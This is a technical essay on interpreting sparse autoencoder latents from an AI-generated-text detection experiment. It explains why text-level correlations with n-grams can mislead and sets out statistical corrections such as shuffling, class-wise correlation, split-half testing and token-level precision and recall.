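For the n-gram question, Scher focused on the latents that best separate the two classes. He first reduced the 24,576 latents to about 330 with several methods, including tests for differences between the classes and a search for large classifier weights. He then used recursive feature elimination, which meant training a classifier on the short list, removing the latent whose weight was closest to zero, and repeating until he had as few latents as he wanted. Classifiers with only a few latents, such as four, still performed well.

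He then computed the correlation $r_{ij}$ between every latent $i$ and every n-gram $j$ across the training texts and kept the highest value for each latent:

$$m_i = \max_j\, r_{ij}$$

With 24,576 latents and 104,830 n-grams, there are about 2.6 billion pairs. A computer can handle them with one matrix multiplication. The analyst subtracts the mean from each column of both tables and divides the column by its standard deviation. If $U$ is the resulting table of latents, $V$ the table of n-grams and $N$ the number of texts, all the correlations are in

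$$R = \frac{1}{N}\, U^{\top} V$$

The full matrix $R$ takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per correlation. It is easier to process a few hundred latents at a time and store only each latent's maximum correlation and the n-gram that produced it.

On average, the latents that best separate the classes had a higher maximum correlation than latents in general. Scher concludes that they seem to be more related to n-grams than the average latent. This gives the correlation claim some support, at least for a small group of latents. However, the highest of 104,830 correlations will usually be well above zero by chance, and a latent and a word can correlate just because both are more common in machine-written text. Scher did not repeat the calculation with shuffled texts or within each class, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects word detection.

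Scher also calls the method imprecise, because it compares means and counts for whole texts, while a latent responds at single tokens. The correlations therefore can't test the rule claim, which is about exactly where a latent fires. They also don't bear on the statistics claim, because Scher never changed a latent inside the running model to see its effect.

### Four latents up close

Scher read the texts that most strongly activated his four best latents. He did this quickly and without the best available methods, and he expects that more effort would produce better explanations.

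Latent 3657 comes closest to a word detector. It often fires on the first noun after "this" or "the" in a sentence, as in "This paper", "This study" or "The tool". Its mean activation correlates at 0.66 with the count of "this", and at 0.65 with the counts of both " paper " and "this paper". The count of "this" therefore accounts for about 44 percent ($0.66^2$) of the variation in the latent's mean across texts. The correlation can't show that the latent usually fires on the noun and not on "this". A rule that matches "this" plus any token is also inadequate, because it matches "this is" and misses "The tool".

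Latent 20629 fires strongly on "of", "in" and "for" in phrases such as "led to the emergence of" and "resulted in the development of". Scher calls it slightly n-gram related, but he found no n-gram that correlates highly with it. To see how this can happen, suppose that the latent fires on a random tenth of all occurrences of "of" and on nothing else, and that the number of occurrences per text follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Then the correlation between the latent and the count of "of" is only $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32. The latent fires more reliably on longer n-grams such as "emergence of", but each accounts for only a few of its firings. We would therefore expect a low correlation whether the latent detects a grammatical pattern or responds to a long list of phrases.

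Latent 23099 sometimes fires on lists, on both the commas and the items between them. On Neuronpedia, it seems to be related to "consider". Scher could not work out what it does overall.

Scher first noted that latent 22154 fires on many tokens in texts about attacks and security. When he looked again some weeks later, he thought it responds to grammatical mistakes, as in "it have curse of dimensionality" or "SE allows to determine", although some of the text where it fires most strongly contains no mistake. The automatic explanation on Neuronpedia mentions technical terms instead. Scher takes this as a reminder that people often see what they want to see. Kuznetsov and colleagues similarly disagreed with Neuronpedia about a latent in Gemma 2 2B. They linked it to overly complex writing, while Neuronpedia linked it to mathematical expressions.

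If latent 22154 responds to mistakes, a short list of n-grams could hardly replace it, because people can make the same kind of mistake with almost any words. It is also one of the few top latents that are more common in human abstracts than in machine-written ones. Its correlation with "this paper" is −0.18, perhaps only because the machine-written ones contain that phrase more often.

### Trading one latent for eight n-grams

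Scher's last test compared how well single latents and small groups of n-grams could separate human-written from machine-written abstracts. For each of the 16 best latents, he took the 1,024 n-grams most correlated with it and used recursive feature elimination to pick the few that best separated the two kinds of abstract. For many of the 16 latents, eight n-grams were enough to match the latent's accuracy. For a couple of them, two n-grams reached about 70 percent accuracy.

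Scher chose the n-grams for how well they classify the texts, not for how well they reproduce the latent, so the result doesn't show that these latents are lists of eight n-grams. Suppose a latent and a group of n-grams each classify 1,400 of 2,000 texts correctly. They could both be right on as few as 800 texts, with only the latent right on another 600 and only the n-grams right on the remaining 600. They would then give the same answer on only 40 percent of the texts, despite each being 70 percent accurate. Testing whether the n-grams can replace the latent would require using them to predict the latent's values on new texts.

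The post's summary seems to contradict this test. In it, Scher writes that n-gram frequencies classify worse than the latents they correlate with, and infers that the latents probably represent something more complicated than n-grams. But in the body of the post, eight n-grams match many of the same latents. Both can be true if the summary compares equal numbers of n-grams and latents. Scher also selected small sets of n-grams from the whole vocabulary, and these did worse than equally small sets of latents, though he still found their performance impressive.

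Even on this reading, the inference in the summary is weak. A latent that fires on exactly eight phrases, all more common in machine-written text, would probably classify better than any one of them because it covers more texts, and a classifier using all eight could match it. This pure n-gram detector would show the same pattern that Scher found for many of the 16 latents. A latent for a broader concept could also show it if eight common phrases together happened to predict who wrote the text equally well.

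The latents that eight n-grams did not match are better candidates for something more complicated. But each might still follow a list of twenty phrases, or depend on n-grams outside the 1,024 that Scher considered.

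## Telling a real correlation from chance and from a shared cause

The 2024 experiment on machine-written abstracts did not determine how much of a latent's maximum correlation comes from detecting words and how much comes from chance or a shared link with machine-written text. The calculations below use its sample size of 2,250 training texts, but their results are not findings from that experiment.

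### The best of 104,830 unrelated n-grams

When a latent and an n-gram are unrelated, their correlation across a limited number of texts will still rarely be exactly zero. If both also follow a normal distribution, the square of their correlation across $N$ texts follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(N-2)/2$, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes. Its mean is $1/(N-1)$, so the correlation typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, its standard error. For 2,250 texts, the standard error is 0.021.

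A single unrelated n-gram will therefore rarely have a correlation above 0.06, but the best of many will. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give a formula for this case. Let $m$ be the largest correlation, ignoring signs, between one variable and $p$ others, when all of them are independent. For large $N$ and $p$,

$$P\big(N m^2 - 2\ln p + \ln \ln p \le t\big) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^{-t/2}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

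The right-hand side is one half when $t$ is about −0.41, which gives the median:

$$m \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln p - \ln \ln p - 0.41}{N}}$$

With 104,830 n-grams, $m$ is about 4.5 standard errors, or 0.095. If the analyst keeps only the highest positive correlation, the median is about 4.4 standard errors, or 0.092. The cruder estimate $\sqrt{2 \ln p / N}$ gives 4.8 standard errors, or 0.101. So a latent unrelated to every n-gram should still have a maximum correlation of about 0.09 to 0.10.

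This chance level depends much more on the number of texts than on the number of n-grams. With 225 texts, it would be about 0.29. With 2,250 texts and only 20,000 n-grams, it would still be 0.084, so the overlap between many columns in the count table matters little.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the language model BERT with random weights, averages its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, and correlates them with whether the sentence is positive or negative. Some of the correlations pass the usual 5 percent significance test, although the model has learned nothing. According to the paper, they would probably not survive a correction for the number of comparisons.

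The correlation of 0.66 between latent 3657 and "this" is about 31 standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain it. Chance is also a poor explanation for the correlation of −0.18 between latent 22154 and "this paper", which is more than eight standard errors from zero.

The formula fails when the data are very uneven. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence*, Shao and Zhou (2014) proved that the simple formula for the largest correlation between any two columns of a very wide table holds only if the probability of extreme values falls off fast enough. A count from a text of only 49 tokens can't be extreme in this sense. But if a latent is zero in all but a dozen of 2,250 texts, its values are still far from a normal distribution, and the formula can be badly wrong.

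### Latents and n-grams that occur in only a few texts

Suppose that a latent fires in $a$ texts, an n-gram occurs in $b$ texts, and both happen in $k$ of them. If we ignore how often or how strongly they occur, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{kN - ab}{\sqrt{a(N-a)\,b(N-b)}}$$

When both are rare, this is close to $k/\sqrt{ab}$. If half of the 104,830 n-grams each occurred in only one text, an average text would contain about 23 of them, and a latent that fired only on that text would correlate perfectly with all 23, even though it might respond to just one of them or to none.

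A minimum document count excludes n-grams that occur in too few texts, but latents need a minimum too. Without one, a latent that fires in only one text still has a correlation of 0.32 with any n-gram that occurs in that text and nine others. To apply a minimum to latents, the analyst counts the texts in which each latent fires at least once.

Requiring a latent and an n-gram to each occur in at least ten texts rules out accidental correlations near 1, but chance can still produce fairly high ones. If we compare a latent that fires in ten texts with 10,000 unrelated n-grams that also occur in ten texts each, about eight of the n-grams will share two texts with the latent, which gives a correlation of 0.20. The formula for normal data predicts a maximum of only 0.08. If the latent and the n-grams each occur in 50 texts, the most correlated n-gram typically shares seven texts with the latent,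 for a correlation of 0.12.

Geneticists have a similar problem. A genome-wide association study tests up to millions of genetic markers for a link with one trait, and rare variants easily produce false links. John, Korte and colleagues (2024), in *Population-aware permutation-based significance thresholds for genome-wide association studies*, dropped variants with a frequency below 5 percent when they analysed 86 traits of wild sunflowers. With the same minimum, a latent would have to fire in about 112 of 2,250 texts. Since most latents fire on fewer than one token in 1,000, this would probably exclude most of them, and the results would describe only the frequent ones. An analyst should therefore state how many latents the minimum removed.

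### When both follow the class label

Even in a very large sample, a latent and an n-gram can correlate because both depend on who wrote the text. Code machine-written texts as 1 and human ones as 0. Let the latent $u$ have a correlation of $r_{uy}$ with this label, let the n-gram $v$ have a correlation of $r_{vy}$, and let $r_w$ be the correlation between latent and n-gram within the classes. Then

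$$r_{uv} = r_{uy}\, r_{vy} + r_w \sqrt{(1 - r_{uy}^2)(1 - r_{vy}^2)}$$

If the latent's correlation with the label is 0.6 and the n-gram's is 0.5, the latent and the n-gram have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with each other, even if they are unrelated within each class ($r_w = 0$). This correlation is three times the chance level. An ordinary latent whose correlation with the label is 0.05 would have a correlation of only 0.025 with the same n-gram.

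This weakens the main n-gram result of the 2024 experiment, which was that the latents that best separate human from machine text have higher maximum correlations with n-grams than other latents do. We would expect this difference even if these latents were no more likely than others to detect words, as long as some n-grams also separate the two classes well.

The correlation of −0.18 between latent 22154 and "this paper" could come entirely from the class label, for example if the latent's correlation with the label were −0.36 and the phrase's were 0.5. The correlation of 0.66 between latent 3657 and "this" is harder to explain this way, because the latent and the word would each need a correlation of about 0.81 with the label, which seems unlikely for such a common word. If those correlations were 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the correlation between the latent and the word within the classes would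 be $(0.66 - 0.30)/0.69$, or about 0.52.

To remove the effect of the label, the analyst subtracts the class average from each latent value and each n-gram count, then correlates the remainders to get $r_w$. Calculating the correlation separately for human and machine texts also helps, because a positive correlation in one class and a negative one in the other can cancel out. Each class has only about 1,125 texts, so its chance level is about 0.13.

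The correction can hide a real correlation when a word occurs almost only in machine-written text. A true "delve" detector then correlates with the word only through differences among the machine texts, and a small sample may contain too few of them. The correction also does not remove other shared causes. A latent for computer security and the word "attack" will correlate within both classes because some abstracts are about security. If the analyst has topic labels, the same subtraction can correct for topic.

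### Shuffling the texts

Instead of relying on a formula, the analyst can measure the chance level by breaking the link between latents and texts. The count table stays as it is, and each text's row of latents goes to a randomly picked text. The analyst recomputes all the correlations, stores the maximum for each latent, and repeats this $B$ times. If $B_0$ of the shuffles give a maximum at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

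$$\frac{B_0 + 1}{B + 1}$$

as in *Leveraging Prior Information to Detect Causal Variants via Multi-Variant Regression*. Recording the maximum accounts for the number of n-grams, since at least one of them exceeds a cut-off exactly when the largest does. Moving whole rows preserves the overlaps between columns, and each latent keeps its own uneven distribution. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, shuffles complete images for the same reason.

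Shuffling also prevents false positives from the rarest latents. If every text contains an n-gram that occurs in no other text, a latent that fires in only one text correlates perfectly with at least one n-gram, both in the real data and in every shuffle. Its p-value is therefore 1, so the perfect correlation is not evidence that the latent detects an n-gram.

The shuffle should keep human and machine texts within their own classes. If it mixes them, the latent loses its correlation with the label, the shuffled maxima fall to about 0.1, and a correlation of 0.30 that comes only from the label looks like a discovery. In genetics, related individuals share both markers and traits, and an ordinary shuffle breaks this pattern. John and colleagues developed a shuffle that preserves it. In their simulations with 2,029 plants and a very skewed trait, the false discovery rate was about 0.15 with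 this shuffle and above 0.5 with the common Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests.

John and colleagues used 500 shuffles, which by their formula is enough to estimate a p-value of 0.05 to within about 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. Their program took around 100 minutes to run 500 shuffles of one trait with 1,000 individuals and a million markers. For latents, 500 shuffles require computing about 1.3 trillion correlations, but each is much simpler than a genetic test, and the analyst has to store only the maxima.

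A latent fails this check if its real maximum correlation lies among the shuffled ones, for example at 0.10 when most shuffles give 0.09 to 0.12. At a 5 percent level, about 1,229 of 24,576 unrelated latents would pass by chance, so the analyst should compare the number that pass with this figure. A latent with a maximum of 0.15 may pass easily even though the n-gram accounts for only about 2 percent of its variation.

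It is therefore useful to report how far the maximum exceeds a baseline. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this for neurons, the units inside the language model itself, looking for ones that respond to the same text in models trained from different random starting points. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They averaged this difference across the other models and called the result the excess correlation. Of 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium, 1,253 had an excess correlation above 0.5, a cut-off they did not claim was principled.

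Their baseline of random mixtures tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions do. A shuffle would test only for sampling error, which is tiny with 100 million tokens. An analyst could similarly compare latents with random mixtures of latents from the same layer. A shuffle also can't show that the model learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

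### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

The highest correlation found among the n-grams usually overstates the true correlation, because chance helped that n-gram rank first. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this kind of error as circular analysis, or double dipping. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the broad rule, drawn by some critics, that nobody should use data twice. Shuffling, for example, uses the same texts to choose the n-gram and to test it, but is valid because every shuffle repeats the choice.

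Splitting the texts also gives an estimate of the correlation's size that isn't inflated by choosing the best n-gram. The analyst finds the best n-gram for each latent on 1,125 texts and measures its correlation on the other 1,125. For an unrelated latent, the correlation will typically be about 0.13 on the first half and between −0.06 and 0.06 on the second, where the standard error is 0.03. A correlation that drops from 0.25 to 0.02 has clearly failed to replicate. Finding a different best n-gram in each half isn't necessarily a failure, because similar n-grams such as " paper " and "this paper" can easily swap ranks.

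Splitting the texts into halves leaves fewer in each, so more latents fall below the minimum document count. Splitting also doesn't rule out a shared cause. If the class label produces a correlation of 0.30 in the first half, it will produce about the same correlation in the second, unless the analyst has subtracted the class averages.

### Several n-grams at once

The single best n-gram badly underrates a latent that follows a list, such as the latent for 200 different years. A sparse regression predicts the latent from a weighted sum of counts and keeps most weights at zero. The usual version, called the lasso, picks weights $w_j$ that minimize

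$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \Big(u_t - \sum_j w_j v_{tj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $v_{tj}$ is the count of n-gram $j$ in text $t$, and both tables have had their averages subtracted. The penalty is the same kind that keeps an SAE's code sparse.

Using more n-grams also raises the correlation that can arise by chance. According to Fan and colleagues, the squared correlation that the best $s$ unrelated predictors can reach is roughly the sum of the $s$ largest of $p$ squared standard normal values, divided by $N$. With 104,830 n-grams and 2,250 texts, the best eight n-grams can reach a correlation of about 0.25 by chance, compared with 0.095 for the best single n-gram. Fan and colleagues also found that the lasso typically keeps far too many predictors when $\lambda$ is set by cross-validation, the standard method. The fit therefore has to be measured on texts that were not used to choose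 the n-grams or their weights. If the correlation is 0.5 on the half of the texts used for fitting and 0.1 on the other half, the regression mostly fit chance patterns in the first half.

Running a separate regression for every latent takes much longer than one matrix multiplication, so it may be best to start with a random sample of latents. The list of n-grams also needs careful reading, because when columns overlap, the lasso may keep one and drop another for no meaningful reason.

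### Ranks, or simply present and absent

A single unusual text can dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose that, in a set of 2,250 texts, a latent has a value of 1 in 100 texts, an n-gram occurs once in each of 100 other texts, and in one further text the latent has a value of 10 and the n-gram occurs 10 times. All other values are zero. The correlation is 0.49, entirely because of that one text. If the analyst records only whether the latent fires and whether the n-gram occurs, the correlation is −0.04.

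This version works best for rare n-grams. It is useless for "the", which occurs in almost every text, and it can't show that a latent fires three times when a word occurs three times. For common n-grams, the analyst can correlate ranks instead of values, which limits the influence of extreme texts but keeps the order. Ranks work less well when most values are zero, because all those texts share the same rank. Neither version helps with a latent that fires in only one text. If the Pearson correlation is high and the other two correlations are near zero, a few texts are probably responsible, and the analyst can find them by sorting on the product of the two centred values.

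## Why text-level counts can mislead about token-level firing

Shuffling the texts and subtracting the class averages help to rule out chance and the class label, but both methods still compare per-text totals, which don't show where the latent fired. If "of" occurs three times in a text and a latent fires three times, the latent may have fired on all three occurrences, some of them or none, and the text's row in the table would be the same in every case.

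### Two latents with a correlation of 0.32

Latent A is the hypothetical case that helped explain latent 20629 above. It fires on 10 percent of the occurrences of "of", depending on the context, and on nothing else. Latent B fires on every occurrence of ten equally common words and on nothing else. To compare them, we assume that all texts have the same length, that every firing has the value 1, and that the count of each word follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. We assume that the words occur independently, and we treat the contexts in which A fires as random.

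For latent A, let $V$ be the number of times "of" occurs in a text, with mean $\lambda$, and let $U$ be the number of firings. $U$ then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $0.1\lambda$, and it is independent of $V - U$, the number of occurrences on which A does not fire. The covariance of $U$ and $V$ is therefore just the variance of $U$:

$$r_A = \frac{0.1\lambda}{\sqrt{0.1\lambda \cdot \lambda}} = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

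For latent B, let each of the ten words have a count with mean $\mu$. The number of firings is the sum of the ten counts, so its variance is $10\mu$. Its covariance with any one of the counts is the variance of that count, $\mu$:

$$r_B = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{10\mu \cdot \mu}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

A list of maximum correlations would rank the two latents equally, although B is a pure word detector and "of" says little about when A fires. Precision and recall at the token level tell them apart:

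| Latent | Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "of" | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | One of its ten words | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | All ten words | 1 | 1 |

Computing the correlation over tokens instead of texts still doesn't distinguish the two latents. With $a$ firings, $b$ occurrences of the word and $k$ matches, the approximation $k/\sqrt{ab}$ from above applies to tokens too. Since $k/b$ is the precision and $k/a$ the recall, this equals $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, which is again 0.32 for both latents. The analyst therefore has to report precision and recall separately.

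If the rule has low recall, it is worth adding more words, which works for B. If it has low precision, it is worth adding context, such as the word before "of", which may or may not work for A. A regression on several word counts would also distinguish the two latents, because its correlation can reach 1 for B but at most 0.32 for A.

The figure of 0.32 for A depends on the Poisson assumption, which many words violate. Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, counted words in 85,432 news stories from 1989. "Somewhat" occurred 1,013 times in 979 stories, close to the 1,007 that a Poisson distribution predicts. "Boycott" occurred 1,009 times but in only 676 stories, instead of the expected 1,003. Even very common words may not be spread evenly. *Variable Word Rate N-Grams* fits the counts of "of", "for", "you" and "church" in 2,583 documents with a distribution that lets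 a word's rate vary between documents.

To see the effect, let the variance of a word's count be $\varphi$ times its mean, and let a latent fire on a random share $q$ of the occurrences. The covariance is then $q$ times the variance of the count, and some algebra gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q\varphi}{q\varphi + 1 - q}}$$

With $\varphi = 1$, this is $\sqrt{q}$ again. For "governors", Church and Gale report a variance about five times the Poisson value. If a latent fired on a random tenth of the word's occurrences, the text-level counts of the two would have a correlation of 0.60, even though the word's precision as a predictor of firing would be only 0.1.

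### A latent that fires one token late

Suppose a latent fires on the token after every "this" and nowhere else. The number of times it fires in each text equals the count of "this", unless the text ends on that word, so the text-level correlation is essentially 1. But the latent never fires on "this". If "this" is one token in 200, the correlation at the same token is about −0.005, and a rule that predicts firing on "this" has a precision and a recall of 0. If the analyst compares each "this" with the latent's value one token later, precision and recall both rise to 1.

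This latent still follows an n-gram rule, since it fires on any token after "this". The text-level correlation correctly indicates that the latent depends on the word and is misleading only about where it fires. If the latent fires only on nouns after "this", as latent 3657 in *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text* often does, the rule must include a list of nouns, and the count of "this" can't show how long that list must be.

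### Words that share texts but not positions

A latent and a word can also correlate across texts even when the latent doesn't fire at a fixed distance from the word. Church and Gale attribute the uneven spread of words like "boycott" to hidden variables such as topic. A story about a boycott is likely to contain the word several times, along with other words on the subject.

Suppose that 5 percent of texts are about computer security, that each of them contains "attack" twice and "malware" twice on average, and that no other text contains either word. A latent fires on every "attack" and on nothing else. If the two counts are independent Poisson counts within the security texts, then with $\alpha$ for the share of such texts and $\theta$ for the average count, the latent's correlation with "malware" is

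$$r = \frac{\theta(1-\alpha)}{1 + \theta(1-\alpha)} = \frac{1.9}{2.9} \approx 0.66$$

The latent never fires on "malware". Its correlation with "attack" is 1, so choosing the word with the highest correlation would give the right answer here, but only if the count vocabulary includes "attack". If the latent fired on only some occurrences of "attack", or on a pattern the count vocabulary doesn't include, "malware" could easily have the highest correlation.

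The correlation also depends on how much of each text the analyst uses. With a quarter of each text, $\theta$ falls to 0.5 and the correlation falls to 0.32. With texts four times as long, the correlation rises to 0.88. Repeating the 2024 test on whole abstracts instead of their first 49 tokens would therefore probably give higher correlations with topic words, even if the latents were the same.

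Text-level counts can also make a word detector look like a topic detector. An informal post, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, looked for latents in GPT-2 small that fire strongly on one category of text and rarely on six others. The latent it found for mathematics fires mainly on the symbols +, =, ^ and /, including in Python code. The post uses only 70 texts and did not test its token-level impressions systematically, but the example shows how a latent can be given a topic label at the text level when a short list of unigrams describes its firing better.

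### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists call a similar error the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) compared the two levels using data from the 1930 US census. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage of people who could not read was 0.946 across the nine geographic divisions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being unable to read was only 0.203.

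The sign of the correlation can change too. Individuals born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate than those born in the United States (a correlation of 0.118), but divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (−0.619). For states, Robinson reported −0.526, which a later correction of the data changed to −0.46. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

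Robinson's explanation applies to latents if we replace regions with texts and people with tokens. The regional percentages come from the totals of each region's table, and many different tables have the same totals. Likewise, the number of times "of" occurs in a text and the number of tokens a latent fires on don't determine how many "of" tokens the latent fires on.

Robinson gives an equation that links the levels. Solved for the correlation over all individuals, $r$, it reads

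$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\; r_w$$

Here $r_e$ is the correlation between group averages, $r_w$ is the average correlation within groups, and $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between groups. This equation has the same form as the one for the class label, with the text replacing the class.

If a word and a latent's firings fall at random over texts of 49 tokens, only about 1/49 of the token-level variance of each lies between texts. The equation becomes

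$$r \approx 0.02\, r_e + 0.98\, r_w$$

The text-level correlation therefore contributes almost nothing to the token-level one. For the latent that fires after "this", $r_e$ is 1 while $r$ and $r_w$ are both near zero.

Robinson concluded that group correlations can't replace individual ones. They are still useful for questions about groups. If an analyst wants word counts to reproduce a latent's mean over each text, perhaps as input to a classifier, $r_e$ is the right measure. The rule claim is about tokens, so testing it requires $r$ and $r_w$.

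### Mean, sum, maximum or last token

When a task does call for one number per text, the analyst has to choose how to pool. The table below gives the pooled values for three made-up texts, none of which has a firing on its last token:

| Pooling | One firing of 6 in 10 tokens | Three firings of 2 in 10 tokens | Six firings of 2 in 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 12 |
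| Maximum | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the mean activation over a text's tokens removes the direct effect of text length, if the analyst also divides the word counts by length. The mean can be the same for three weak firings as for one strong one. It also dilutes a signal that appears at only a few tokens, which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes for language model activations. Analysts often mistakenly include padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length, and this lowers the mean of short texts.

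The sum counts repeated words, as a word count does, but long texts have higher totals of everything. Suppose that half of the texts have 100 tokens and half have 300, and that a latent fires on 3 percent of tokens and an unrelated word also appears on 3 percent. Their totals then have a correlation of 0.6, entirely because of length. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only the largest latent values at each token before summing over the text. This discards some weak firings, so a test of n-gram rules cannot compare them with words.

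Maximum pooling mostly ignores repeated words, and a single odd firing can determine the result. The maximum also depends on length, because the latent has more chances to fire in a longer text. A latent that fires on a random 1 percent of tokens has a maximum above zero in 39 percent of 49-token texts and 99 percent of 490-token texts.

Last-token pooling makes sense for a model's raw activations, since attention can collect information from the whole text at the final position, but it is nearly useless for word detectors. A latent for "delve" is zero at the last token unless the text ends on that word. We would expect a latent that fires on one token in 375 to fire on the last token of only six of 2,250 texts.

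In published comparisons, no single way of scoring a text from its token activations is best for every purpose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* scores company-related texts on three themes, and the last token worked best for environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum over all tokens separated texts less well than the last token in every case. But its directions were fitted at the last token, so the result mainly shows that such directions don't transfer to other positions.

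Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, pooled each latent's activations over one turn of a chat, using either the maximum or the sum, and listed the 128 highest latents. A language model given the descriptions of these latents picked the right turn out of ten 95.0 percent of the time with maximum pooling and 87.0 percent with sums. Maximum pooling did worse than sums (0.617 against 0.647) on how closely the descriptions matched a summary of the turn's content and style, although two other measures of coverage gave conflicting results.

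Der and colleagues say the matching score is high because maximum pooling brings up rare latents tied to specific words. The choice of pooling can therefore affect how many word detectors a researcher finds in the same SAE. Ranking latents by their maximum and reading the top of the list will probably turn up more of them than ranking by the sum.

Whatever the method, the analyst should run the SAE on each token before pooling. An average of many activation vectors doesn't resemble the single vectors the SAE was trained on. When Der and colleagues passed averaged activations through an ordinary SAE, the normalized reconstruction error was 0.355, compared with 0.162 for single tokens.

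### Matching n-grams to tokens

The token-level test starts by locating every n-gram in the model's own tokens. Many tokenizers can report the characters that each token covers. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "delve" in two, and number the characters of "They delve into data." from 0:

| Token | Characters | Word n-grams that end here |
|---|---|---|
| "They" | 0–3 | "they" |
| " del" | 4–7 | none |
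| "ve" | 8–9 | "delve", "they delve" |
| " into" | 10–14 | "into", "delve into" |
| " data" | 15–19 | "data", "into data" |
| "." | 20 | none |

The analyst marks the token that contains the last character of each n-gram, because the model has not processed the whole n-gram before that point. Marking " del", the first token of "delve", would make a perfect "delve" detector appear to fire one token late. Earlier work cited by Der and colleagues also supports marking the last token, since it found that models gathered information about a multi-token name there.

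A character n-gram that ends in a space can be matched to the wrong token. Most tokenizers attach the space to the following word, so the n-gram " paper " in "this paper shows" ends inside the token " shows". A latent that fires on "paper" would then seem to fire one token early. Dropping the final space before looking up the token fixes this.

The next step is to compare the marks with the latent's firings at the same token and one or two tokens later. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the n-gram ends at token $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be 1 if the latent fires there. For a lag of $k$ tokens,

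$$\text{precision}_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_{i+k}}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad \text{recall}_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_{i+k}}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Both sums run within each text, so a word at the end of one text is never matched with a firing in the next. A lag of one covers "this paper", and a lag of two covers "this new paper". Reporting each lag separately is better than accepting a firing anywhere in the window, because a latent that fires on a random tenth of tokens would fire at least once in about 27 percent of three-token windows, which could look like a weak rule.

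A lag of −1 is also worth checking, because a latent may fire on the token before "of" when the model predicts that word. In a text-level count, that latent would look like a detector for "of".

To separate variation within texts from variation between them, the analyst subtracts each text's average from $w_i$ and from $f_i$, then correlates the remainders at each lag to get $r_w$. The correlation between the text averages is $r_e$. A high $r_w$ at some lag means that, within texts, the latent tends to fire at that lag from the word. If $r_e$ is high and $r_w$ is near zero at every lag, a shared topic is the more likely explanation for the correlation between text averages.

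Estimating how well a token-level rule would match a latent's firings by chance requires a different shuffle. The analyst can shift the latent's values along each text by a random number of positions, wrapping values that pass the end back to the start. This keeps the number of firings per text and most of their clustering, so any text-level correlation stays the same. A rule that predicts which tokens the latent fires on should have much higher precision and recall on the original data than on the shifted copies.

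This takes little storage. For the training texts of the 2024 experiment, only the values above zero would need to be stored, about 7 million out of 2.7 billion. Counting matches for one latent then means looking up a few hundred positions, so it is also practical to try the longer rules that automated searches produce.

### Latents that fire at scattered positions

Some latents fit no word at any lag and don't fire steadily throughout a topic either. Der and colleagues observe that latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a text, while many others detect specific words or syntactic patterns. They don't count either group. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model reading a passage by Newton, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita in a row. The most active latents of an existing SAE design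 change at almost every token, and the two changes of subject are hard to see.

Suppose a latent fires on five tokens in a 49-token text about computer security: "the", "system", a comma, "which" and "remote". The label "computer security" predicts that it fires on all 49 tokens, so its precision is about 0.1. If "the" occurs four times and the latent fires on one of them, the rule "the" has a precision of only 0.25. But at the text level, the latent might correlate strongly with "attack", and a reader who sees only its top passages would probably accept the topic label.

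One possible cause is the SAE's limit on firing. Under TopK, a latent whose value before the cut is 1.0 at every token fires only where fewer than $k$ other latents have a higher value, so it may drop out at tokens where many latents represent details specific to that token. A penalty on latent values can have a similar effect, because the latent then tends to fire only where it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The pattern would then come partly from the SAE, even if the model represents the topic throughout the text.

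Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, provide some evidence for this. They tested ordinary SAEs on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Instead of asking only whether a latent fires, they measured how far the model's activation points in that latent's direction, a number $p$. Their measure of persistence after $\tau$ more tokens is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{average } p \text{ at } \tau \text{ tokens after a firing} - \text{average } p \text{ overall}}{\text{average } p \text{ at a firing} - \text{average } p \text{ overall}}$$

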